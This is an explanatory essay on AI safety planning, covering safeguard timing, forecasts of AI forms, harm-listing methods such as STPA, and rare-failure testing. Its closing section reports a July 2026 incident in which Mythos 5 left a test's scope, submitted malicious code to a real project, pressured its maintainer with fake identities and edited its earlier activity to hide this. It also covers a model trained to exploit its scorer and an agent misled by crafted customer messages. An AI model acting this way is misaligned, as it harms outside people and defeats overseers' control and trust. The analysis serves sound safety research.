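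Finally, the rule assumes that waiting would save the full cost of 1. The threshold is lower if the company will build the safeguard eventually, because starting now adds only the extra expense of doing it early. The threshold is higher if waiting a few months would show that the safeguard is unnecessary or make it much cheaper. A company can often avoid an all-or-nothing choice by paying first for the slowest part of the work, such as hiring specialists or designing the test, and deciding on the rest when it has a better forecast.

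## Preparing for forms of AI that were not predicted

A safeguard can be ready on time and still fail if the danger comes from a kind of system nobody prepared for. Suppose a company expects a dangerous capability in 2028 and spends two years learning to test a single model for it. If the capability does appear in 2028, but comes from thousands of copies working together, the test may miss it because each copy passes on its own.

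The form advanced AI will take is therefore a separate question from how soon it will come. Some predictions about its form are now old enough to compare with the systems that were built. Developers trained language models mainly to predict text, then ran them as agents, first alone and later in large teams.

### Tools and agents

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a charity that studied the dangers of AI, assumed that advanced AI would be an agent acting in the world to achieve a goal. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that the charity had overlooked a safer possibility, which he called tool AI. Both kinds of system calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the result and leaves the decision to a person, as Google Maps does with routes. Programmers could separate the calculation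 from the action in nearly all existing software, so he thought a tool should be "our default picture" of advanced AI. He saw no reason to expect a system with no goal of its own to trick people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered that tool AI would be hard to build and was not obviously how developers would proceed, according to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, went further and predicted that agents would displace tools. Part of the argument is economic. If a person's approval takes up a share h of the time needed for each decision, then improving the software can never speed up the whole process by more than

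1 / h

If a person's work takes up half the time a process needs (h = 1/2), the process can at most double in speed, however fast the software becomes. Companies in a race will therefore want to remove the person.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what to read, run a calculation or try an experiment will learn more than one that can't. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so it should never perform worse than a tool. This last argument assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and it concerns performance rather than safety.

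Gwern was right that AI would move from answering to acting. Companies first sold language models as chatbots that could only answer, then connected them to browsers and computers because customers wanted them to do the work. Karnofsky was right that answering and acting can be separated, since the same model answers in one product and acts in another. But the separation turned out to be very easy to undo, because a model that can write a program becomes an agent once somebody connects it to a machine that runs the program. The hope that tools would be honest has held up less well, since even chatbots that can only talk flatter their users.

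Neither of them foresaw the route AI development took. Gwern expected systems that learn by acting to pull ahead, but language models got most of their broad knowledge from predicting text, which involves no action. In a later note, Gwern admits that the possibility of a tool containing agent-like planning had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model, imitated agents so well.

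### One system or many

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three types of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. Bostrom thought that any of them could eventually produce the others. The three types are more a classification than a forecast, so events could hardly refute them.

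In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made the riskier prediction that advanced AI would be a collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. AI would improve because its developers automated research, without any single machine needing to rewrite itself. He concluded that general agents with open-ended goals would offer "no compelling value", since the services could do anything useful that such agents could.

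Drexler's account of how AI would improve has held up well. AI now leads a substantial share of Anthropic's research, and the process that develops new models is separate from the models customers use. His prediction that AI systems would be specialised has mostly failed, because one model now translates, programs and answers medical questions. In 2023 he accepted that language models had undercut his argument that general systems would be too complex, though he pointed out that developers still adapt these models to particular jobs.

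Whether Drexler was right about agents depends on what "agent" means. The services he described always included agents with limited tasks, and the agents companies sell are mostly of this kind. It is too early to judge whether anyone will gain by building an agent that pursues open-ended goals and transforms itself.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task people routinely do, and suggests that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report that none could produce alone: one coordinates the work, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The paper warns that such a patchwork might have no clear moment of arrival. It could grow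 gradually, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces better software for dividing up the work.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is the best example so far of a collective form of AI. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid equations always behave well, and others that they can break down. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

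The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, their work would have taken one agent about 100 years. The true figure is lower because some joined late. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. It also notes that the solution owed much to a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

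This supports the general prediction that advanced AI might work as a collective, but it is weaker evidence for the patchwork. The agents ran on one company's model, and that company deliberately assembled, isolated and monitored the team. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about general intelligence that emerges unplanned in a network, where no single developer could add safeguards. There seems to be no good evidence that such intelligence has emerged. OpenAI also gave no comparison with a single agent working for longer, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from teamwork and how much from a stronger model.

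### Existing methods or new ones

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for planning around "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI built without new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought the chance of this was above 10%. He argued that researchers could start on its safety at once, because they could already experiment on similar systems, and even if advanced AI took another form, it would probably share many of the same techniques. He also guessed that an hour of safety work would be worth about ten times as much if advanced AI came within 15 years. AI built that soon would probably use existing methods, because there would be little time to discover new ones.

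This prediction has the best record, although Christiano expected most of the training to be by trial and reward, and much of it was by predicting text. His accuracy depends on what counts as a new idea. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, lists the landmark discoveries behind language models. Three of them came after Christiano wrote: the transformer design of 2017, the chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022, and long reasoning before an answer in 2024. All three were additions to large neural networks, which he already had in mind.

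The essay uses the list to answer people who say AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. The gaps between the listed discoveries shrink from 43 years to two, so one more discovery might not take long. But recent discoveries may look more important now than they will later, which would make the gaps seem to shrink faster than they did.

*Foom & Doom 1* predicts a more abrupt change, in which a different kind of AI replaces language models, needs "frighteningly little training compute", and goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 30 person-years of research or less. The author admits that this last belief is unusual. Nothing that language models have done can confirm or refute these predictions, but they matter for planning because much of today's safety work relies on AI being expensive to train.

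### Whether AI has a final form

If AI systems help design their successors, advanced AI may not reach a final form for a very long time. People who put off safety work until they know that form could wait just as long. During the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI replaced the agents' model with a further-trained version, so the system that finished the work was different from the one that started it. OpenAI called the result "a snapshot in time" rather than a culmination.

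A more useful idea is the last form of AI that people can still correct. Once an AI system can stop people from withdrawing it, or too much depends on it for them to do so, mistakes in its design may be permanent. Planners need safeguards for that form and every earlier one, and they can't assume that the last correctable form will be the most advanced.

Some features of AI will probably persist through many changes of design. AI will still run on chips, use electricity, and need some channel for affecting the world, and somebody will own the machines. Safeguards tied to these features should last longer than those tied to one way of building a model.

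### Checking safeguards against forms

To turn this into a procedure, a planner can list the plausible forms of AI and the proposed safeguards, then judge whether each safeguard would still work for each form. The table shows this for four forms and four safeguards. The marks are rough judgements, and they don't show whether a safeguard would be sufficient by itself.

| Safeguard | One agent | Tool that only answers | Many cooperating agents | Automated research department |
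|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one model | Holds | Holds | Weak | Weak |
| Limits on training compute | Partly holds | Partly holds | Weak | Weak |
| Monitoring of actions | Holds | Weak | Partly holds | Partly holds |
| Liability for damage | Holds | Partly holds | Partly holds | Partly holds |

Testing one model doesn't show what a team of models can do. In an automated research department, where AI systems do most of the work of building better ones, the test also goes out of date whenever a new version replaces the old one. Developers could test whole teams and retest each version, but a realistic test of a team may cost as much as the work itself, and the work on Navier–Stokes cost millions of dollars.

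Limits on training compute work only if a dangerous capability needs a large training run. A team of AIs becomes more capable without further training when its owner runs more copies. A research department may also find ways to train an equally capable model with less compute.

Monitoring actions suits a single agent, but there is little to monitor in a tool because the user takes the actions. A team of agents can produce too many messages for people to read. At one message a minute, a person would need 45,000 hours, or more than 22 working years, to read the Navier–Stokes messages, so other AI systems would have to do most of the reading. They might also need to analyse the network of agents as a whole. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its design monitors agents only singly and in pairs. Tomašev and colleagues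 suggest mapping which agents communicate and looking for stable, busy clusters that might be acting as one intelligence.

Liability encourages care by making the owner of a harmful system pay. It works best when one owner's agent causes damage that the owner can afford. With a tool, the developer and the user can each blame the other. With many agents from different owners, responsibility becomes hard to trace, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "problem of many hands". They propose giving every agent an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. This would help with a patchwork, but OpenAI's team didn't need it because one company owned every agent. A research department also has one owner, but the damage may not appear until several models later.

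None of the four safeguards works for every form of AI, and none works fully for cooperating agents or automated research. A developer that relies on testing single models and limiting compute is least prepared for these two forms, which frontier companies are now building. Additional safety funding should probably go to testing teams of agents and monitoring networks.

### The cost of planning for several forms

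One objection to planning for many forms is that each gets less effort. Safety researchers are scarce, and four half-built safeguards may protect people less than one that works. Suppose the four forms have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, only one will arrive, and work on one form is useless for the others. If doubling the effort always doubled the benefit, the planner should put everything into the most likely form, for an expected benefit of 40% of the maximum, compared with 25% for an equal split.

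But the first work on a neglected form usually achieves more than the last work on a familiar one. If the benefit grows with the square root of the effort, the single bet still yields 0.4, while an equal split yields

√0.25 = 0.5

The best division gives the four forms about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3% of the effort, and yields about 0.55. Planners should therefore favour the most likely form without ignoring the others. Christiano's point about urgency is also a reason for planners to favour forms that could arrive soon, since they will have more time to prepare for the rest.

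The example also understates the value of spreading effort, because work on one form often helps with another. Sarma and colleagues observe that plans for harder scenarios often produce tools that work well in easier ones. Software that can track 10,000 agents can also track one, although it would do little about a tool whose user acts on a dangerous answer. Several forms can also exist at once. Companies already run chatbots, single agents and teams of agents, and have automated part of their research, so work on any of these is unlikely to be wasted.

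A planner listing possible forms of AI can leave out any that would not change which safeguards to build. For example, the same safeguards might work equally well against a robot that acts in a warehouse and an agent that acts on a computer. The AI described in *Foom & Doom 1*, which could be trained with little compute, should be listed separately even if it is unlikely, because any limit on training compute would be weak against it.

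## Listing the harms a new system could cause

Once developers know roughly what a system will be like, they can list the harms it might cause. Researchers do this in a paragraph of a paper, engineers with diagrams and tables, and planners by imagining a disaster and then explaining how it happened. Each approach finds harms that the others tend to miss.

### Statements by researchers

In 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and other computer scientists proposed in *It's Time to Do Something* (archived in 2021) that peer reviewers should make authors discuss the likely harms of their work as well as its benefits. They compared computer science to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments but ignored the side effects. They would still publish a paper likely to do more harm than good, but wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals with that problem. They answered the objection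 that nobody can predict how people will use a technology by arguing that authors already predict the benefits, with no more certainty.

That is a good answer, but their first suggestion was to cover only relevant harms that had received significant media coverage. This would stop authors from ignoring known harms but would do little to find new ones.

The NeurIPS conference adopted the idea in 2020 and required a statement of broader impact in every paper. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of all papers and 25% of theory papers effectively opted out. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, but this measure is crude because the "negative" in "no negative effects" counts as a negative word.

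Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the study covered how specific and certain the authors were, which areas they wrote about (such as privacy, jobs and the environment) and what remedies they recommended. A study like this shows which harms researchers have in mind, but not whether those are the right ones to consider.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The replacement checklist included a question about negative effects on society. The old statement had not counted towards the page limit, but any discussion of harm now did. The organisers added a page to make room, though authors could use it for results instead.

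The rules in 2026 are looser than the 2018 proposal. NeurIPS still requires the checklist, but tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. ICML requires an impact statement, but supplies one that authors may copy word for word, which mentions many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires a statement about the use of AI tools and makes the ethics statement optional.

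Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML can send a paper to an ethics committee, which can comment on it, but only the conference's programme chairs can reject it. They rarely reject a paper on ethical grounds. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) records one such rejection at NeurIPS in 2021, along with several conditional acceptances.

Requiring authors to discuss limitations gets them to write something, but they may not think hard about harm. After two leading language-research conferences, ACL and EMNLP, made a limitations section compulsory, only 95 of 16,067 papers lacked one, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere (*What Limits Us?*, 2026). In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the checklists of 3,214 EMNLP papers from 2025 and found that 53% of authors dismissed the question about risks. Some who said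 they had discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details.

The 53% figure probably overstates the carelessness. It seems to include many "not applicable" answers, because Jinnath and Zhao counted only 223 explanations for a plain "no" among the 1,809 main-track papers, and some of those explanations were blank. "Not applicable" may be an honest answer for a narrow technical paper. A plain "no" can also be reasonable. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "no" because it discusses only a benefit, which is making it harder for researchers to manipulate their data.

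Listing harms is hard even for authors who make the effort. The ethics guidelines of the journal TMLR note that real-world effects often come from many papers together, so they are hard to trace to any one. ICML's *Research Ethics* does not require authors to cover every speculative use of a general-purpose method. That is fair to a student with a faster training method, but frontier models are built from such methods, so the harms of most concern may fall outside every author's statement.

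### Review before funding

Researchers usually write a conference statement after finishing the work, when the design is hard to change. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, described in *ESR* (2021), takes place earlier. Before receiving any money, applicants for certain AI grants must describe the risks to society and what they will do about them, then discuss their answers with a panel drawn from across the university.

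The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. Of the about 26 researchers who answered a survey afterwards, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. With so few responses, the true share influenced could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that skipped the review, and people may be polite about a panel that can hold up their grants. Even so, this is better evidence of changed decisions than there is for the conferences. Other funders could copy the process, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funders' criteria usually refer to public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

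Researchers also seem to want more help. Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists for the 2023 study *"That's important, but..."*. The interviewees generally thought it important to anticipate unintended consequences but rarely did so, because they had no procedure to follow and publishing quickly helped their careers.

In *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023) pointed out that even conferences in their own field, AI ethics, did not explicitly enforce a requirement for impact statements, perhaps because people assume that work on ethics does no harm. They also recommended listing harms before discussing remedies, because people otherwise concentrate on the problems they know how to fix.

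### System-theoretic process analysis

Engineers have more systematic methods, such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for complex machines. Accidents in such machines often happen even though no part has broken. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control, in which whoever or whatever directs a process gives a bad command or fails to give a good one. This approach suits AI because, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses, an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still cause harm.

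Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and lets it issue refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone.

The analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes the people concerned would not accept. The shop could lose money, a customer could fail to get money they are owed, and a customer's private details could reach a stranger. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss under bad conditions. Here the hazards are that the agent pays refunds nobody is owed, that owed refunds go unpaid, and that the agent can open one customer's records while talking to another. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how to turn a hazard into a constraint by inverting it. The first hazard here becomes "the shop must not pay a refund it does not owe".

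The second step is to draw who controls what, and what information comes back. A table can stand in for the usual diagram.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Agent | Set refund rules, suspend refunds | Weekly totals, complaints |
| Agent | Payment system | Issue a refund | Payment confirmations, order and return records |
| Payment system | Shop's bank account | Transfer money | Bank receipts |

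Two problems are already visible. Managers see totals only once a week, so a theft could go unnoticed for several days. Customers are also not on the list of controllers, yet the agent reads their messages alongside the managers' rules. If a customer can word a message so that the agent treats it as a manager's order, the customer controls the refunds.

Third, the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives four possibilities.

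| How the command could be unsafe | Agent issues a refund | Managers suspend refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Refuses a refund that is owed | Let a fraud continue |
| Given when it shouldn't be | Refunds an item nobody returned | Block every refund because of one bad claim |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Pays before the warehouse has the item | Act after the money has gone |
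| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Keeps repeating a payment | Leave the suspension on after the fraud ends |

The fourth step is to look for causes. The agent might pay a refund before the warehouse has the item even when everything works as designed. The order record might change to "returned" as soon as the customer prints a postage label, the warehouse might update its records only at night, or the developer might have trained the agent on customers' ratings, which are higher when refunds are quick. The early refund could also happen because a customer pasted in a fake note from the warehouse.

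*RL-STPA* (2026) counts deriving safety requirements from the causes as a fifth step. The shop could make the payment system reject any refund without a warehouse scan. This check is better than another instruction to the agent because it works however the agent was misled. The payment system should also reject a second payment on the same refund number, and managers need an alert within minutes.

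The $200 limit turns out to give little protection. If thieves find a wording that works and use it in 500 conversations overnight, the shop loses

500 × $200 = $100,000

Requiring a person to approve each refund once the total reaches $5,000 in an hour would limit the loss over eight hours to $40,000. But on the day of a product recall, the same rule would delay refunds owed to customers, which is the second hazard. STPA can't settle that trade-off, but it lets managers make it deliberately.

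The method's main strength is that every requirement can be traced to a loss, so an engineer who wants to remove the warehouse check to speed up refunds can see what it is for. However, the method takes a lot of work. Ten agents with 20 commands each would give 10 × 20 × 4 = 800 cells to consider, most with several possible causes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests that language models could do the repetitive parts.

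Leveson and John Thomas write in their 2018 handbook that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found everything those methods found and more. In some cases, they report, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not heard about. That is an impressive test, but they developed the method themselves, and a longer list of scenarios is not always more accurate.

STPA also finds only the routes to losses that analysts named at the start. *E-LENS* (2025) notes that a loss can be a loss of fairness, but the shop's analysts didn't think of that. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so nobody can draw its whole control structure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* applies the method to AI that escapes human control, and one of its constraints is that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. A developer can meet this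 constraint only if it knows what the model can do, which requires testing the model.

### Imagining the failure first

A scenario exercise is much less structured. People describe how the system might come into use, then work forwards to the consequences. In the backward version, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised as the "premortem", they assume the project has already failed and write down why.

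The shop's staff might imagine that a year has passed and the company has switched the agent off in disgrace. Somebody will probably write that fraudsters shared a trick online, which also came up in the STPA. Somebody else might write that the agent refunded customers who complained angrily but refused polite ones with the same problem, and that a newspaper found out by comparing their messages. The list of losses didn't include this kind of unfairness. So it makes sense to hold the exercise first and start the STPA from its results, then use the STPA to trace how each failure might happen.

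There is less evidence for premortems than their popularity suggests. In a 1989 experiment, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people explained an event at greater length when told it was certain, and that it made little difference whether the event was in the past or the future. Supporters' frequent claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it goes back to this experiment, which did not measure whether the reasons were correct. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found in 2010 that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing pros and cons did. That may help an overconfident team, but it doesn't show that the team finds the right dangers.

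Language models can help people list possible harms with less effort. For *AHA!* (2023), Buçinca and colleagues combined a list of ways an AI system can misbehave with a list of people it might affect, then asked paid participants and a language model to fill in what could go wrong. This produced 4,113 examples of harms for five proposed uses of AI, and the participants and the model together gave more varied examples than either did alone. In a 2024 study of *Farsight*, a similar tool, 42 people who were building AI applications became better at spotting harms on their own after using it.

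Neither study followed the applications to see which harms occurred, so both results are only about the lists of possible harms. Language models also learn mostly from what people have already written, so they are probably good at reminding a team of harms that someone has already listed and less reliable at identifying harms that nobody has described, although today's models are far stronger than the ones in these studies.

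### How good has foresight been?

Few of these lists are old enough to check, but the longest of the 2020 NeurIPS statements is. It ran to 4,337 words and accompanied OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It named misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays among the likely misuses, and it reported tests for bias by gender, race and religion. People have since used language models for all of those misuses. The statement covered deliberate misuse better than harm to ordinary users. It concentrated on misuse, bias and energy, and did not dwell on people growing attached to a chatbot, a harm that has since led to lawsuits.

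The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* offer a much longer record. The 2001 volume has 14 case studies and the 2013 volume adds about 20. In many of them, officials or companies had a credible warning and did not act for decades. Examples include leaded petrol, asbestos and diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. A trial in 1953 found that DES didn't work, but American doctors went on prescribing it until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. Hardly anyone could have listed that cancer as a possible harm in 1953, but doctors already had enough reason to stop prescribing DES, because a drug with no benefit isn't worth even an unknown risk.

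Critics of precaution reply that many warnings turn out to be false. For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and judged that only four were cases of needless regulation: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on food irradiation, and the response to southern leaf blight, a maize disease. In many of the other cases, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, or no regulator had acted.

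The four false alarms are a minimum, and 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. Some of the unsettled risks may turn out to be harmless. The count also leaves out alarms that regulators ignored, many of which could have been false. Suppose scientists give 100 warnings, 20 of them correct, and officials ignore half of the correct warnings and half of the false ones. An editor looking for harmful delays will find the 10 correct warnings that officials ignored, but a researcher looking for needless regulation will not count the 40 false ones.

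The choice of case studies has the same weakness, since the editors mostly picked technologies already known to have done damage. A reader who knows what harm occurred can easily find the one letter in the archive that predicted it. The volumes do show that someone often foresaw the harm and that people failed to act on the warning. They therefore give strong reasons to investigate a credible warning quickly, but much weaker reasons to ban a technology because of it.

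### Telling a useful list from a ritual

Olteanu and colleagues warn of a "checkbox culture" in which people complete the forms without engaging with the problem. Readers can usually tell from the entries. Someone who writes "The system may have negative social effects" hasn't identified who would be harmed, and nobody could ever show the claim to be wrong. A more useful entry would be "Customers who don't write English well may lose refunds of up to $200", because the shop's staff can see from it whom to ask and what to measure.

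A useful list also changes decisions. Each entry should lead to a safeguard, a further test, a delay or a signed statement that the company accepts the risk. If a team lists 40 harms and then releases the system unchanged and on schedule, the list probably had no effect. The original design may already have been safe enough, but then the team should be able to say which feature deals with each harm.

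Finally, somebody has to go back and check. Suppose the shop finds after a year that its agent has caused 15 kinds of harm, and that 10 of them were among the 40 on its list. The list caught

10 / 15 = 67%

of the harms that occurred. A list of 400 vague entries might have caught all 15, so the shop should also work out how many entries came true. That is 25% for the shorter list and about 4% for the longer one. A low figure need not mean a bad list, because a harm that the shop prevented never appears in the complaints. For this reason the shop should count near misses as well, such as false refund claims that the payment system blocked.

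The five harms missing from the list deserve the most attention, because they show whether the shop needs to search better next time, perhaps by asking customers, or to add safeguards that work even against harms nobody listed.

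## Testing and safeguards for behaviour nobody listed

A system can pass a test for every harm on a list and still fail after release, either because the failure was too rare to show up in testing or because nobody thought to look for it. Statistical methods work well for rare failures but poorly for those nobody thought to look for.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent trials that resemble real use. The chance that they see no failure is

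(1 − p)ⁿ

At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate they can't rule out is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials, the model could still fail 3 times in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that is

100,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 30,000 failures

Testers would need 300 million clean trials to bring this down to a single failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when failures are much rarer than one in n, a sample of n trials almost always contains none. Such a sample therefore can't distinguish a failure rate of one in ten billion from a rate ten billion times lower.

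The rule also depends on testers recognising failures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with a small share of users. A few expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, so they didn't record it as a failure.

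Capability tests can also fail by being too easy. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

### Estimating failures too rare to appear

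Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so testers can calculate the chance that a question will produce a harmful answer even if the model never gives one during testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast how likely harmful answers are when far more people ask questions. Engineers use similar statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels.

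Suppose that, out of 1,000 test questions, 100 have at least a 0.01% chance of drawing out a harmful answer, 10 have at least a 0.1% chance, and one has a 1% chance. If testers asked each question once, they would have a more than 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers. But questions that are ten times as dangerous are only ten times as rare. If that pattern continues, one question in 50,000 has at least a 50% chance of drawing out a harmful answer, and a million questions from the public would include about 20 of these.

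The paper tested such forecasts on harmful answers involving 19 substances, using 100 to 1,000 questions at a time. The forecasts predicted well how often dangerous questions would turn up later, even though the test set contained none. To make measurement easier, the paper tracked the probability that a model would reveal keywords instead of whole answers, though an answer that reveals a keyword does not necessarily give usable instructions.

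The method improves on counting failures, but somebody still has to name the behaviour first. The forecast also assumes that the public's questions will resemble the test questions, which may not hold for people who deliberately choose questions to misuse the model.

### Open-ended audits and internal states

An open-ended audit leaves more room for behaviour the testers did not expect. The testers give a second model, the auditor, a short description of a situation. The auditor invents the details, plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the model being tested tries to use, and follows up when something odd happens. A third model then scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

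Anthropic released an audit tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025 and first tried it on 14 models in 111 situations. Some models tried to report a fictional employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Hardly anyone would have listed this behaviour as a possible harm. But an auditor still depends on what it has learned about how models go wrong, and a few hundred situations cover very few of the ways people will use a model.

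Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it calculates while processing text. They look for patterns in these numbers that go with a particular idea, such as "this is a test", then measure how active each pattern is. This can reveal things the model doesn't write down. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that outside auditors need much more access than an ordinary customer has.

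### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI had given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

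In the most serious run, Mythos 5 went outside the exercise to look for a way in. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The behaviour went on for three days before general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and AISI then stopped every run within an hour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible without going beyond its scope, but this doesn't fully explain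 the behaviour, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

The harm was unforeseen but probably foreseeable. AISI had considered and accepted the risk of giving weaker models internet access, but did not revisit that decision quickly enough. An earlier warning had also gone unnoticed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real third party's system during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this case because it left out some tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the case in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

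Mythos 5 had often described the maintainer as simulated, so AISI investigated whether the attack was an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe replaying the episode from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue. A simulator supplied every response so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would hurt anyone.

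After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Five of the six other models in the replays also often attacked after answering that it would do harm, although for three of them this mismatch between answer and action depended on how the researchers worded the question.

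Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments for its actions. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and call this "motivated reasoning". The test really did simulate a network, so errors in that direction are natural and not conclusive evidence of it. The attacks are harder to explain as mistakes in cases where the model could correctly identify the harm.

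To find out how common the behaviour was, the researchers used Petri to run eight models through 100 simulated security challenges.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
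| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

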